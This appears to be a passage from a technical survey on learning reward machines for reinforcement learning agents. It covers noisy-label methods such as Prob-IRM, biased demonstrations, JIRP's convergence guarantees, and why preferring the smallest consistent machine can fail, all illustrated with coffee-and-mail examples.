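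The learner needs definite traces, so Prob-IRM draws ten from each noisy one. At every step, it includes each event with the probability just computed. If the office detection is certain, six or seven of the ten samples from a successful walk through the coffee square would typically include the coffee. Prob-IRM then removes empty labels and immediate repeats. In an earlier version of the work, *Learning Robust Reward Machines from Noisy Labels*, Parać, Nodari and colleagues (2024) rejected the simpler option of keeping only the most likely trace with a single weight, because it discards the alternative readings.

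Each distinct sampled trace carries a penalty, which grows with the number of identical samples. Prob-IRM also divides it by the number of examples with the same outcome, so that common failures do not swamp rare successes. The learner, an inductive logic programming system called ILASP, then minimises

score = length of the machine's rules + penalties of the traces it gets wrong.

In the missed-coffee example, suppose the third state needs extra rules of total length 9. If the faulty trace mo carries a penalty of 4, the two-state machine scores better, so the learner ignores the error. If the sensor repeats the same misreading until the penalty reaches 10, the learner adds the spurious third state, so the score protects against occasional errors but not against one that keeps recurring.

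Prob-IRM allows up to ten states from the start and uses however many give the best score. It cannot add states one at a time until every example fits, because the learner can always make a small machine "fit" by ignoring traces, so the search would stop too soon.

The machine's current state is uncertain, so Prob-IRM tracks a probability for each state. After the coffee detection above, it assigns about 0.65 to "coffee fetched" and 0.35 to the initial state. The policy takes these probabilities as input, along with the agent's observation of the environment.

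Prob-IRM decides when to learn a new machine by measuring how surprising each episode's outcome was, because relearning after every contradiction would let noise trigger a new machine. If the current machine gave the actual outcome a probability *p*, the error is −ln *p*. Relearning starts when the average error since the last machine was learned exceeds 0.6, which corresponds to a typical probability of about 0.55. One outcome with a probability of 0.01 has an error of 4.6, but it raises the average over 100 otherwise well-predicted episodes by only about 0.05. The method also waits for a minimum number of episodes and keeps the old machine unless the new one has a better score. With these safeguards, thresholds from 0 to 2 made little difference to performance on the coffee-and-mail task.

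### Results at three noise levels

Parac and colleagues compared Prob-IRM with an agent that had a correct handcrafted reward machine and tracked the machine's state probabilistically, as Prob-IRM does. They also tested ISA, Furelos-Blanco and colleagues' method, which treats sensor readings as correct, and Recurrent PPO, which uses a neural network with its own memory and no reward machine. The tasks came from OfficeWorld and from WaterWorld, where the agent must touch moving coloured balls in a given order.

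The noise affected only the sensor for the first required event, except in the task that allows coffee and mail in either order, where it affected both sensors. "Sensor confidence" is the probability that a detection is correct, so a confidence of 0.8 means that one detection in five is false. If coffee is as rare as in the earlier example, the sensor must be right on about 99.5% of individual readings to reach that confidence. Even so, an agent that takes 100 steps without passing a coffee machine has about a 0.38 chance of at least one false detection.

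| Task | Prob-IRM | ISA | Recurrent PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coffee, then office | Matches the handcrafted machine at 1.0, 0.9 and 0.8 | Good at 1.0, much worse at 0.9 and 0.8 | Never succeeds consistently |
| Coffee and mail, then office | Comparable to the handcrafted machine at all levels | Good at 1.0, even worse than on coffee with noise | Fails |
| A, B, C, D in order | Solves it at 1.0 and 0.9, declines at 0.8 | Good at 1.0, fails with noise | Fails at all levels |
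| Red, green, blue | Solves it at all levels | Good at 1.0, much worse with noise | Much slower |
| Red before green, blue at any point | Matches the handcrafted machine | Worse with noise | Slower, but solves it |
| Red, green, blue, cyan | Solves it at all levels | Fails even at 1.0 | No progress |

Prob-IRM's decline on the four-location task came from one particularly difficult set of maps. Parac and colleagues attribute ISA's failure on the last task to their training set-up, not to noise. The set-up gave ISA many conflicting examples at once, which made the learning problem too large to solve in time.

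The scores measure the reward the agents earned, not whether their machines were correct, so they are only indirect evidence of spurious states. ISA could do badly because it learned a wrong machine, or because false detections moved a correct machine into the wrong state. A side experiment favours the first explanation. Parac and colleagues ran Prob-IRM on the coffee task with all the relevant sensors noisy and a confidence of 0.8, but counted any event with a probability above 0.7 as certain. Every detection passed that threshold, so the agent used essentially the same raw labels as ISA, yet it still performed well. Prob-IRM probably did better because it could leave bad traces unexplained. With a threshold of 0.9, no detection passed and the agent learned nothing.

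Noise also increased the share of running time spent searching for a machine. On the four-location task, ILASP took an average of 0.18% of the total at a confidence of 1.0, 1.75% at 0.9 and 27% at 0.8. The 2024 version tolerated less noise. When every relevant sensor in the coffee task was noisy, Parać and colleagues found that it worked reliably down to a confidence of about 0.75, but at 0.5 the runs did not finish within 24 hours.

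At a confidence of 0.8, agents learned to visit up to three locations in order, but did worse with four and drastically worse with five. Parac and colleagues explain that the chance of an error-free successful trace falls exponentially with the length of the task. If each required event has a 0.8 chance of appearing in a sampled trace, all of them appear in 51% of samples for three locations, 41% for four and 33% for five. False detections make error-free traces even rarer. The agents' performance fell more sharply than these percentages, much as the automaton learners in Abbadingo failed suddenly when their samples became too sparse.

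The simulated sensors may also be easier to handle than real ones, because their error rates are fixed and known. In another test, Parac and colleagues replaced them with simple classifiers trained on 1,000 random episodes. The classifiers' average F1 score, which accounts for both false and missed detections, ranged from 0.59 for the decorations the agent must avoid to 0.95 for the mail. Neither Prob-IRM nor the handcrafted machine led to optimal behaviour, though Prob-IRM did only slightly worse than the handcrafted machine.

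### Rare but valid traces

A learner that can ignore noisy traces may also ignore valid ones. If mco is a valid but unusual route and mo is a misreading, both may appear only a few times and carry similar penalties for being ignored. When Parac and colleagues made the total penalty for ignoring traces small relative to the penalty for adding rules, Prob-IRM learned machines too simple to solve the coffee-and-mail task reliably.

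They also describe a case in which this happens without noise. The agent earns a reward for reaching either A or B. The penalties for ignoring traces add up to 10, and the penalty for each additional edge in the machine is 6. After one visit to each place, both traces carry a penalty of 5, so the learner ignores B because that penalty is smaller than the one for adding an edge. After a second visit to B, its penalty rises to about 7 and A's falls to about 3, so the learner switches to a machine that accepts only B. As visits to A accumulate, it switches back. It never learns that both places earn the reward, because the penalty for ignoring the less frequent one is always less than 6. In practice the switching would soon stop, since the hundredth switch needs about 500 million additional traces.

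The danger increases as the agent settles on one route and other valid traces become rarer. To counter this, Prob-IRM generates extra examples from its current machine. It lists the paths to success and failure, forms shorter sequences by leaving out steps, and labels each sequence with the outcome the machine predicts. Each generated example counts a quarter as much as a sampled one. These examples substantially sped up learning on the four-colour task at a confidence of 0.8. But a machine with a spurious state generates examples that support that state, so the technique could preserve an error along with the rare valid routes.

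### When the learned machine beats the handcrafted one

With noise on the coffee, office and decoration sensors, Prob-IRM outperformed the handcrafted machine on the coffee task. The handcrafted machine can move straight from the initial state to success if coffee and office occur together. This transition is correct for true events, but with noisy sensors every step adds a little probability that both have occurred. The episode ends once the combined probability of success and permanent failure reaches 0.5, and an agent could reach that point over a long walk without having done anything. The learned machine accumulated this probability more slowly, so fewer episodes ended early.

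Prob-IRM makes such errors worse because it treats every reading as independent evidence when tracking the machine's state. In an example from Parac and colleagues, the agent stays on the coffee square and receives the same reading three times. The probability that it has coffee rises from 0.65 to 0.88 and then 0.96, although the repeated readings add no information.

A learned machine that differs from the designer's is therefore not always wrong. It may be compensating for the sensors, in which case its advantage could disappear when someone replaces them. A state that tracks mail can do the same if the coffee sensor often fails to detect coffee and the mail lies beside the coffee machine, because a mail reading is then evidence that the agent has coffee. A machine that uses this evidence can predict rewards better than the true machine in that building, but it will be wrong in a building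 where the mail is somewhere else.

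## Biased demonstrations and traces collected by the agent's own policy

More data makes an unlucky sample less likely, but it does not help when the way people or agents produce the traces causes the same coincidence every time. Suppose every demonstrator passes the mail slot on the way from the coffee machine to the office. Then no number of demonstrations can show whether the reward depends on the coffee, the mail or both.

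Habits can have nearly the same effect even if demonstrators differ. Suppose 5% of people take a direct route that avoids the mail, and each person always takes the same route. If ten people record 100 runs each, the chance that none of the 1,000 traces avoids the mail is 0.95¹⁰, or about 0.60. If the route were drawn independently for each run, that chance would be below 10⁻²². Recording more people would reduce the 0.60 chance, but recording more runs from the same ten would not.

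Collecting traces from a new demonstrator can remove a bias caused by the first one's habits, but not one caused by the building's layout. Suppose the office is at the entrance, and a one-way corridor leads from there past the coffee machine, then past the mail, and back. The only traces that reach the office are o, cmo, cmcmo and so on. Eight two-state tables fit o and cmo. Two of them, which track whether the number of coffees or of mails is odd, fail on the second lap. The other six, including "mail reached" and "latest event was mail", give the correct reward for every trace that this building allows.

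### When every recorded run succeeds

People who record demonstrations often keep only the successful ones. If every trace is cmo with reward 1, a one-state machine with no memory can reproduce all the data by giving reward 1 for every arrival at the office, and no machine is smaller. This machine puts the empty history and c in the same state, so it misses the one distinction the task requires.

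Learning from positive examples therefore needs a criterion besides fit and size. One option is tightness, or preferring the machine that rewards the fewest sequences within some limit on the number of states. There are 15 sequences with at most three coffees or mails before the office. The one-state machine rewards all 15, the true machine rewards 11, and the three-state machine that requires coffee, then mail, then office rewards 5. Choosing by size alone gives the one-state machine, and choosing the tightest of the three gives the three-state machine, which has a spurious state. Choosing the tightest machine turns anything that all the demonstrators did into a requirement, so it works only if their routes vary in every respect that doesn't matter.

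Another option, used by Parac and colleagues, is to turn the beginnings of successful and failed traces into extra examples that the machine must neither accept nor reject. The trace cmo gives the learner the unfinished traces c and cm, which rule out a machine that accepts as soon as the agent finds the coffee. These unfinished traces show when success came but not which earlier events it depended on, so a machine that accepts every arrival at the office still fits the examples.

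A good demonstrator avoids the failures and detours that contain the missing evidence. Of the five traces that together identify the coffee task, an expert never produces o or mo, which earn nothing, and has no reason to produce cco, because the second coffee wastes time. The expert therefore produces only co and cmo, or only cmo if the mail lies on the way. A forgetful demonstrator who goes from the mail to the office without coffee would be more useful, because mo rules out six of the eight two-state tables.

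### What an expert's behaviour reveals

An expert's choices during a task carry information that the outcomes do not. If the expert turns left at a junction after one history and right at the same junction after another, some difference between the two histories must matter. Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay (2025) work out how much of the reward machine an observer can recover from such differences in behavior alone, without seeing any rewards, in *Learning Reward Machines from Partially Observed Policies*.

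They assume that the expert knows the machine's state *u* and takes action *a* in environment state *s* with probability π(*a* | *s*, *u*). The observer sees *s* and the labels but not *u*, and so describes the same behaviour by label sequences:

π_PT(*a* | *s*, σ) = π(*a* | *s*, δ*(u₀, σ)),

where δ*(u₀, σ) is the state that the machine reaches from u₀ after the label sequence σ. Shehab and colleagues call π_PT the prefix tree policy. It gives the expert's action probabilities for every attainable label sequence and every environment state to which that sequence can lead.

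The solver's constraints are the pairs of label sequences for which π_PT differs in the same environment state. One such pair is enough to rule out the one-state machine. An expert may act identically in two machine states that give different rewards, so identical behaviour does not show that two sequences led to the same machine state. After finding a machine that satisfies the constraints, the method chooses reward values that make the observed behaviour optimal.

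At best, a method can use this information to recover the machine up to the behavioural equivalence mentioned earlier. Shehab and colleagues call two machines policy-equivalent in a given environment if their optimal policies produce the same prefix tree policy. Sequences of length |*S*| × *k*² suffice for recovery up to this equivalence, where |*S*| is the number of environment states and *k* is an upper bound on the number of machine states.

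*Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories* proves the same bound when the labelling function is also unknown, by cutting out loops. If the true and learned machines run side by side, there are at most |*S*| × *k*² combinations of an environment state and two machine states, so a longer sequence must visit some combination twice. Removing the steps between the two visits leaves the final combination unchanged, so a disagreement that appears after a long sequence also appears after a shorter one.

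The bound is usually higher than necessary. In a task where the agent patrols four rooms in order on a 4 by 4 grid, the bound is 256, but sequences of length 6 were enough. The solver found six machines, which differed only in the names of their states. When Shehab and colleagues put hallways between the rooms, the shortest sequence that reaches the last stage grew from three labels to five, and the method succeeded with sequences of length 9.

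These results assume that the observer knows the expert's action probabilities after every attainable sequence up to the chosen length, including sequences the expert would rarely produce. The expert in the theory occasionally produces them because it maximises reward plus a bonus for randomness, and so gives every action some probability. An expert that always takes the best action would never show what it does after a mistake.

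With recorded demonstrations, the observer must estimate the probabilities from counts. Shehab and colleagues separate two histories only if the difference in behaviour is too large to be chance. Suppose the records contain *n* visits to the same environment state after each history, let |*A*| be the number of actions, and let *d* be half the sum of the absolute differences between the two sets of estimated probabilities. The method separates the histories if

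2(2^|*A*| − 2)e^(−*nd*²/2) ≤ α,

where α is a small threshold chosen by the user. With four actions and α = 0.001, an expert who turns left 80% of the time after one history and 20% after the other, and otherwise turns right, reveals the difference in 57 visits after each. If the figures are 55% and 45%, it takes 2,048.

Small differences like this are likely when an event lies close to the expert's route. If the mail is almost on the way to the office, an expert who needs the mail will behave much like one who does not. With too few visits, the learner will miss a distinction that matters. It also makes the opposite mistake when a pair of histories passes the test by chance, which forces it to separate histories that belong together.

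Shehab and colleagues measured such false pairs with a simulated robotic arm that had to touch blue, yellow and red targets in that order. From a million recorded trajectories, the test with α = 0.001 produced 1,472 pairs, of which 1.9% were false. No machine satisfied all the pairs, so they switched to a solver that satisfies as many as possible. It found two machines that differed in more than the names of their states. When they used the true machine to remove the false pairs, the solver found the same two. The remaining ambiguity therefore came from the demonstrations rather than errors in the test.

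They also applied the method to real mice, using 200 recorded paths of 22 steps each from thirsty animals in a maze with 127 locations. With a limit of two states, they found a single machine, in which a mouse first seeks water and then explores or goes home. This agrees with earlier descriptions of the animals' behaviour. But the solution is unique only under the two-state limit, and there is no known true machine to compare it with.

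### Two machines with the same policy

A block-stacking task from Shehab and colleagues shows why policy-equivalence is weaker than correctness. A robot must put three blocks into one configuration and then into another, without passing through a forbidden configuration. It earns a reward of 1 at every step from the time it succeeds, but if it enters the forbidden configuration, it earns 0.2 once and nothing afterwards.

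The true machine has four states: start, first configuration reached, finished and failed. Whatever the robot does, it earns 1 in the finished state and 0 in the failed state. It has no reason to prefer any action in either state, so it acts at random in both, and an observer sees the same behaviour after a success as after a failure.

The solver accordingly found a three-state machine that fits the behaviour. This is possible because the finished and failed states can be merged into one end state that gives no reward, with all the reward moved to the step that enters it. Shehab and colleagues discount rewards by a factor of 0.99 per step, so a reward of 1 at every step forever is worth 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100.

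| | Four-state machine (true) | Three-state machine |
|---|---|---|
| Reward for finishing | 1 now and at every later step | 100 once, then 0 |
| Discounted value of finishing | 100 | 100 |
| Reward for the forbidden configuration | 0.2 once, then 0 | 0.2 once, then 0 |
| Behaviour afterwards | Random in both states | Random in the end state |

The two machines give the robot the same incentives at every point where its choice matters, so the expert's policy is identical under both. But the three-state machine is missing a distinction between success and failure, which lead to different future rewards under the true machine. This distinction would matter if the robot could later end the episode early. Under the true rewards, it should keep going after a success, but the three-state machine would give it no reason to.

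When Shehab and colleagues allowed four states instead of three, the solver found more than 1,000 solutions for sequences of length up to 8. They conclude that singling out a machine as large as the true one requires longer sequences. Longer sequences would eliminate some candidates but could not eliminate the three-state machine in the table, because it produces the same policy at every length.

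Policy-equivalence can also hide spurious states. Machines that give the same rewards on every attainable trace always have the same optimal policies, so the six tables that remain in the one-way corridor are all policy-equivalent there. No amount of watching an expert in that building will show whether the expert wants the coffee or the mail.

### The loop of acting, contradiction and relearning

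An agent that gathers its own traces can make the mistakes an expert avoids. Xu and colleagues designed JIRP to use these mistakes. The algorithm starts with an initial machine and no counterexamples. In each episode, the agent usually takes the action that looks best given the machine's current state and otherwise acts at random. If the machine predicted the episode's rewards correctly, the agent keeps it. If not, JIRP stores the trace, infers a new minimal machine from all the stored traces, and resets the estimates of how good each action is.

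A possible run on the coffee task, starting from a machine that never pays anything, looks like this.

| Trace | Predicted reward | Actual reward | Next machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| o | 0 | 0 | No change |
| cmo | 0 | 1 | One state: every arrival at the office pays |
| o | 1 | 0 | Two states: mail reached |
| mo | 1 | 0 | Two states: odd number of coffees |
| co | 1 | 1 | No change |

JIRP does not store the first o, because it did not contradict the machine, and so the agent has to repeat that failure later.

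Wrong machines in this run last longer when they predict too little reward than when they predict too much, because the agent seeks out the rewards it expects. "Mail reached" predicts a reward for mo, so the agent tries to collect it and soon discovers the mistake. "Odd number of coffees" is wrong only about traces such as cco, for which it predicts no reward. An agent that believes this machine has no reason to go to the office after a second coffee, so it will find the error only by acting at random.

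How long that takes depends on how much the agent explores. Suppose it picks one of four actions at random 10% of the time, so each non-preferred action has a probability of 0.025. In the OfficeWorld layout described earlier, the office is three moves from the coffee machine. The shortest walk that produces cco goes back for a second coffee before continuing to the office, which requires three non-preferred moves. The probability of that walk in an episode is at most 0.025³, or 1 in 64,000.

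### What the convergence theorem guarantees

As mentioned earlier, JIRP's machine comes to agree with the true one on every attainable label sequence in the limit of infinitely many episodes. Xu and colleagues prove that this happens almost surely (with probability 1), and that the agent's policy becomes optimal as well, under the following conditions:

- The agent keeps exploring, so that every available action always has some minimum probability.
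- JIRP infers a minimal consistent machine each time, not just a small one.
- Episodes can last at least 2^(*m*+1) × (*k* + 1) − 1 steps, where *m* is the number of environment states and *k* is the number of states in the true machine.

The proof first shows that JIRP can change its machine only finitely many times. The true machine fits every stored trace, so a minimal machine never has more states than the true one. There are only finitely many machines within that size, and JIRP never returns to one that a stored trace has contradicted. If the final machine were wrong about some attainable sequence, it would also be wrong about one that fits within the episode length. An agent that never stops exploring would almost surely produce that sequence eventually and trigger another revision.

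The required episode length includes a factor of 2^*m* because a label sequence may be consistent with many positions, and the proof has to cover every set of positions. For the coffee task in OfficeWorld, which has 108 squares, the formula gives more than 10³³ steps. Xu and colleagues used episodes of 1,000 steps in their office experiments, along with their faster state-merging method, for which the guarantee does not hold. The agent still reached optimal policies within 150,000 training steps, so the conditions are sufficient but far from necessary for good performance.

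Even if all the conditions hold, the theorem covers only traces that can occur in the training environment. In the one-way corridor, JIRP could settle on any of the six remaining two-state tables. Each has the smallest possible number of states, leads to an optimal policy in that building, and fits every attainable trace, so the agent could run forever without contradicting it. In an ordinary building, where the agent can visit the coffee machine and the mail separately, five of the six would give wrong rewards.

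Given enough time, exploration therefore removes biases that come from the demonstrator's or the agent's habits, but not those that come from the environment. Once an agent stops exploring, new counterexamples can come only from the routes it already prefers.

### Examples generated from the machine itself

This narrowing of routes causes another problem for methods that tolerate noise. JIRP treats every stored trace as a hard constraint, so a trace of a rare route still constrains the learned machine after the agent stops taking that route, but Prob-IRM can ignore a rare trace. Parac and colleagues point out that an agent following a learned machine may record successes along only one path, with few of the failures and unfinished runs that the learner needs to identify the intermediate states.

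The remedy of generating extra examples from the current machine can preserve its mistakes along with what it has learned correctly. For example, the machine for "coffee, then mail, then office" has only one path to success, cmo. Leaving out steps in every possible way gives six shorter sequences: cm, co, mo, c, m and o. The machine labels cmo a success and the other six unfinished, because in the original task an early visit to the office does not end the episode. Six of these seven labels are correct, but co should be a success, and it is the only sequence that would expose the spurious state.

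Prob-IRM adds a fresh set of these generated examples after every episode, and each counts a quarter as much as one of the ten traces sampled from a real run. If the sensors are accurate and the different outcomes carry equal weight, one real run of co counts as much as 40 generated copies of the false example. The real evidence therefore outweighs the false examples only if the agent takes the direct route in more than one episode in 40. In practice, unfinished traces are usually the most numerous and so carry less weight each, so the real evidence could probably be less frequent than that and still outweigh the false examples.

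An agent that follows the wrong machine has little reason to take the direct route even that often, because in that machine collecting the mail comes first. Prob-IRM's safeguards against needless relearning also make the wrong machine harder to replace. The machine's average error stays low as long as the agent keeps passing the mail, and any replacement must score better on a set of examples that includes those generated by the old machine.

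Setting the weight of the generated examples to zero would remove this advantage for the existing machine, but it would also remove the protection for correct knowledge about routes the agent no longer takes. Telling the two cases apart requires a new run along the disputed route, because the generated examples contain no information about the task beyond what the machine already encodes.

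## Why preferring the machine with the fewest states does not reliably help

A learner that cannot collect new runs has to choose among the machines that fit the traces it already has. Most methods pick one with the fewest states, which Xu and colleagues describe as an Occam's razor strategy. This works when the sample is rich enough, but with a poorer sample it can select a machine that encodes a coincidence in the traces instead of the true task.

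### The case for small machines

If the traces are accurate and contain a characteristic sample, the smallest consistent machine is the true one. Suppose the true machine has *n* states. The sample includes *n* histories, one for each state, and for every pair of histories, a continuation on which their rewards differ. Any consistent machine must put these histories in *n* different states, so none can have fewer. In a machine with exactly *n* states, each transition must lead to one of those *n*, and the sample rules out all but the correct one. Larger machines, such as the tree of prefixes, also fit the sample, but the sample does not determine their predictions for new traces.

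JIRP's convergence proof also depends on minimality. Without it, a learner could respond to each counterexample by adding a few states for that trace alone, and could go on doing so forever.

Smaller machines also require fewer value estimates. Tabular Q-learning in OfficeWorld keeps 108 × 4 = 432 estimates for each machine state, so a ten-state machine needs 4,320 and a two-state machine needs 864. Corazza, Gavran and Neider add in *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* that minimal machines help people interpret a task whose reward structure is unclear.

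### When the coincidence needs less memory than the task

Suppose the true task is now "coffee, then mail, then office". The smallest correct machine has three states: no coffee yet, coffee fetched, and mail collected after coffee. In the training building, the only route to the mail passes the coffee machine. The records contain o with reward 0, co with reward 0 and cmo with reward 1.

A two-state machine can fit these traces. Because o and co both give a reward of 0, the machine must stay in its initial state after coffee, and mail must then move it to the rewarding state. The traces do not determine the transitions out of the rewarding state, so four two-state machines fit. The table compares their predictions with those of the true machine on three new traces.

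| Machine | States | cmco | cmmo | mo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coffee, then mail (true) | 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Mail reached | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Latest event was mail | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Odd number of mails | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Mail reached, until the next event | 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

All four of the smallest consistent machines, which have two states, wrongly predict a reward for mo. A solver that starts with one state and adds states one at a time stops at two, so it never tries the true machine. In the earlier coffee task, the true machine was among the smallest candidates, so the learner could have picked it by luck.

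"Mail reached" has both kinds of fault. It has a spurious state because it separates the empty history from m, though the two are reward-equivalent in this task. It also fails to separate the empty history from c, though going on to the mail and the office earns a reward only after coffee.

More data from the same building makes the wrong machine look better supported. The traces cmco and cmmo, each with reward 1, rule out the other three two-state machines and leave "mail reached" as the only smallest machine. This machine gives the same rewards as the true one on every trace the building allows, because nobody can reach the mail without passing the coffee. The trace mo with reward 0 would force the learner to add a third state, but that trace cannot occur in this building.

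The gap in size can be larger. A task that rewards reaching room D after visiting rooms A, B and C in order requires a machine with four states. If the rooms lie along a single corridor, a one-state machine that rewards reaching D fits every trace.

Hyde and Santos trained several neural networks on tasks from the OfficeWorld benchmark, some with memory and one that received only the current state. On the coffee task, the network without memory did as well as the others because, they explain, the shortest path to the goal happened to include the coffee machine. The network's success shows that an agent can perform well in one layout without the memory that the task requires, although it did not learn a reward machine.

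Toro Icarte and colleagues also discuss choosing the machine whose optimal policy earns the most reward. That rule would not help here either, because an agent that heads for the mail passes the coffee machine on the way. The "mail reached" machine and the true machine therefore both lead to full reward in the training building.

### Ties among the smallest machines

Even when the smallest consistent machines include the true one, the learner still has to choose among them. In the coffee task, the traces o and cmo leave eight two-state machines. The number of tied machines can also grow with the number of states required. With mo (reward 0) added to the traces for "coffee, then mail, then office", 54 three-state machines tie as the smallest consistent ones, and only one of them is correct.

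Coffee in the initial state must now lead to a second state, and mail must lead from there to a third. Mail in the initial state can lead to either of the two states that give no reward. The other three transitions, coffee from the second state and coffee or mail from the third, can each lead to any state, which gives 2 × 3³ = 54.

Hyde and Santos break ties by minimising the number of transitions between different states. On the original coffee task, this reduces the eight machines to two, "coffee fetched" and "mail reached", each with one such transition. The chance of picking the right one at random rises from 1/8 to 1/2, but the second criterion gives no reason to choose coffee over mail.

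In practice, their count could favour tracking the mail. Their method has no list of events, so it counts distinct steps, each defined by a starting square, an action and a resulting square. Suppose the successful runs enter the coffee square from two sides but always enter the mail square from the same side. Tracking coffee then takes two state-changing steps and tracking mail takes one, so the tie-break selects mail. Tracking a step along an empty corridor would also take only one state-changing step, and would separate the runs equally well if every successful run contained that step and no failed run did.

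### What counts as small

Hyde and Santos also assume that the machine never returns to a state it has left, which makes their solver much faster. This restriction did not matter for the tasks they tested, but it can add states in other tasks. For a task that gives reward after an odd number of coffees, an ordinary machine alternates between two states. A machine that cannot return to earlier states needs a new state for every coffee, so it needs five states if the longest trace contains four coffees.

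Parac and colleagues measure size by the length of the machine's rules instead. Events that leave the state unchanged need no rules, so only edges between different states add to the length. If each literal (a condition or its negation, including the rule's head) adds one to the length, an edge that requires only coffee has length 4, and an edge that requires coffee, no office and no decoration has length 10. A machine with more states but simpler edges can therefore have a shorter description.

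Restrictions on the edges also affect the number of states. The Prob-IRM experiments allowed at most one edge between any two states, and an edge could combine conditions with "and" but not with "or". The task "reach coffee or mail" needs two states when the machine is written as an ordinary table. Under this restriction, it needs either an extra state, so that coffee and mail can have separate edges, or a single edge that requires every other event to be absent.

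The designer's choice of what counts as an event can reverse which of two machines is smaller, and so determine whether the size preference selects the true machine or one that relies on a coincidence. In the original coffee task, with the traces o and cmo, the labelling function might report coffee at every step while the agent carries it. The final label of the successful run then contains both coffee and office. A one-state machine that rewards this combination is correct, and it is smaller than any machine that has to store whether the agent has passed the mail. If the labelling function instead reports mail continuously and coffee only on pickup, the one-state machine is the one that rewards mail, and the true machine needs two states.

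### Why Prob-IRM does not add states one at a time

Noise makes the preference for fewer states even less reliable. As in the missed-coffee example, one label error can make the smallest consistent machine larger than the true one, and Verginis and colleagues give a case in which no machine fits at all. A noise-tolerant learner avoids both problems by leaving some traces unexplained, but then it can no longer determine when it has enough states.

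Suppose, for example, that the learner has the successful trace co and the unfinished trace o, each with a penalty of 30, and that each simple edge has length 4. The machine may have one or more working states besides the accepting and rejecting states.

| Machine | Working states | Rule length | Penalty | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edges, accepts nothing | 1 | 0 | 30 | 30 |
| Accepts every arrival at the office | 1 | 4 | 30 | 34 |
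| Coffee, then office | 2 | 8 | 0 | 8 |

If the learner had to fit both traces exactly, it would find no solution with one working state and would move on to two. With finite penalties, any machine with a finite score counts as a solution. The search would therefore stop at one working state and return the machine that accepts nothing, which has a score of 30, even though a machine with two working states has a score of 8.

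This is why Prob-IRM makes all ten states available from the start. Parac and colleagues note that some methods for accurate traces also fix a maximum number of states in advance, so the approach is not limited to noisy traces.

The score still favours short machines, so it can lead to the same mistake as a search by state count. For "coffee, then mail, then office", the mail-only machine needs two edges and the true machine three, so their lengths are 8 and 12. If no trace visits the mail without coffee, the mail-only machine scores better by 4. If such traces exist but their combined penalty is below 4, Prob-IRM still selects the mail-only machine, even though those traces contradict it.

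### The cost of finding a smallest machine

Preferring the smallest machine also assumes that the learner can find it. E. Mark Gold's 1978 work implies that deciding whether a machine with at most *k* states is consistent with the sample is NP-complete. No known algorithm solves every such problem in polynomial time, meaning time bounded by a fixed power of the input size. The problem can be solved in polynomial time if the sample contains every string up to a given length, but it becomes NP-complete again if even a small fixed fraction of those strings is missing.

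Even a nearly smallest machine can be hard to find. In *The Minimum Consistent DFA Problem Cannot be Approximated Within any Polynomial*, Pitt and Warmuth (1993) studied deterministic finite automata (DFAs). Let opt be the number of states in the smallest DFA that fits a sample. They proved that, for any constant *k*, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a DFA that fits the sample with fewer than opt*ᵏ* states, unless P = NP. The result holds even for an alphabet of two letters.

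It also holds for tasks like the coffee task, where the reward comes only at the end. If the two letters are c and m, each string in the sample becomes a trace when o is added to the end. The trace earns 1 if the string should be accepted and 0 if not. A reward machine that fits these traces is then an automaton that fits the strings, with the same number of states apart from the end state.

*Pre-Reduction Graph Products* (Chalermsook, Laekhanukit and Nanongkai, 2014) strengthened the result by showing that finding an automaton within a factor of *n*^(1−ε) of the smallest is also hard for any ε above 0, where *n* is the size of the sample. The tree of prefixes already achieves a factor of about *n*, because it always fits the sample and has roughly one state per recorded symbol. In the worst case, an efficient algorithm can therefore guarantee almost no improvement over the tree.

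These are worst-case results, and solvers do find the smallest machines for simple tasks, but the time can still rise quickly. Hyde and Santos report total solving times of about 0.1 seconds for the coffee task and 0.6 seconds for the mail task, both with two states. Delivering both items took about 4,200 seconds, and patrolling four rooms took 12,000. Rewards along the way greatly reduced solving time. When the agent had to cook, eat and leave, the solver needed about 4 seconds with a reward at each stage and about 1,100 seconds with a single reward at the end. When they added washing to the task, the solver took about 154 seconds with a reward at each stage, but with a single final reward it reached no stable solution in 100,000 seconds.

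Faster heuristics such as state merging can make the same error as an exact search and add another. Xu and colleagues' merging method starts from the prefix tree and sends any transition still missing at the end to a sink, which the machine never leaves, with a fixed but arbitrary output. On the traces o, co and cmo for "coffee, then mail, then office", the method can merge c with the empty history, because o earns 0 after both. Mail then leads to the state where o earns the reward, even without coffee. No trace records another coffee or mail after that point, so the method sends both transitions to the sink.

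The result is a mail-only machine with a third state, the sink. If the sink outputs 0, the machine wrongly predicts no reward for cmco, as well as wrongly predicting a reward for mo. It has as many states as the true machine, so even knowing the correct size would not reveal these errors.

### What the Occam bound guarantees

Learning theory offers a more precise argument for small machines. *Occam's Razor* (Blumer, Ehrenfeucht, Haussler and Warmuth, 1987) shows how many traces are enough for a consistent machine to predict well, if the learner chooses from a finite set of machines *H* fixed in advance.

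Suppose the traces are independent draws from one distribution, and call a machine bad if it mispredicts a reward on more than a fraction ε of traces from that distribution. A particular bad machine fits one random trace with a probability below 1 − ε. It fits *N* independent traces with a probability below (1 − ε)ᴺ, which is at most e^(−ε*N*). There are at most |*H*| bad machines, so the probability that any of them fits the whole sample is below |*H*|e^(−ε*N*). To keep this at or below δ, it is enough that

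*N* ≥ (ln |*H*| + ln(1/δ)) / ε.

A machine with three states, four labels (c, m, o and no event) and rewards of 0 or 1 has a table of 12 cells. Each cell has three possible next states and two possible rewards, so |*H*| = 3¹² × 2¹², or about 2.2 billion. With ε = δ = 0.05, the bound is (21.5 + 3.0)/0.05, or about 490 traces. So with probability at least 95%, every three-state machine that fits 490 random traces is right on at least 95% of further traces from the same source. The bound also covers smaller machines, because adding unused states turns them into three-state tables.

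The same formula gives these figures for other sets of machines.

| Machines allowed | Size of *H* | Traces sufficient |
|---|---|---|
| 2 states, 4 labels | 65,536 | 282 |
| 3 states, 4 labels | 2.2 billion | 490 |
| 10 states, 4 labels | about 10⁵² | 2,457 |
| 3 states, 256 labels | 6⁷⁶⁸ | 27,582 |
| 3 states, 4 labels, only o pays and ends the episode | 157,464 | 300 |

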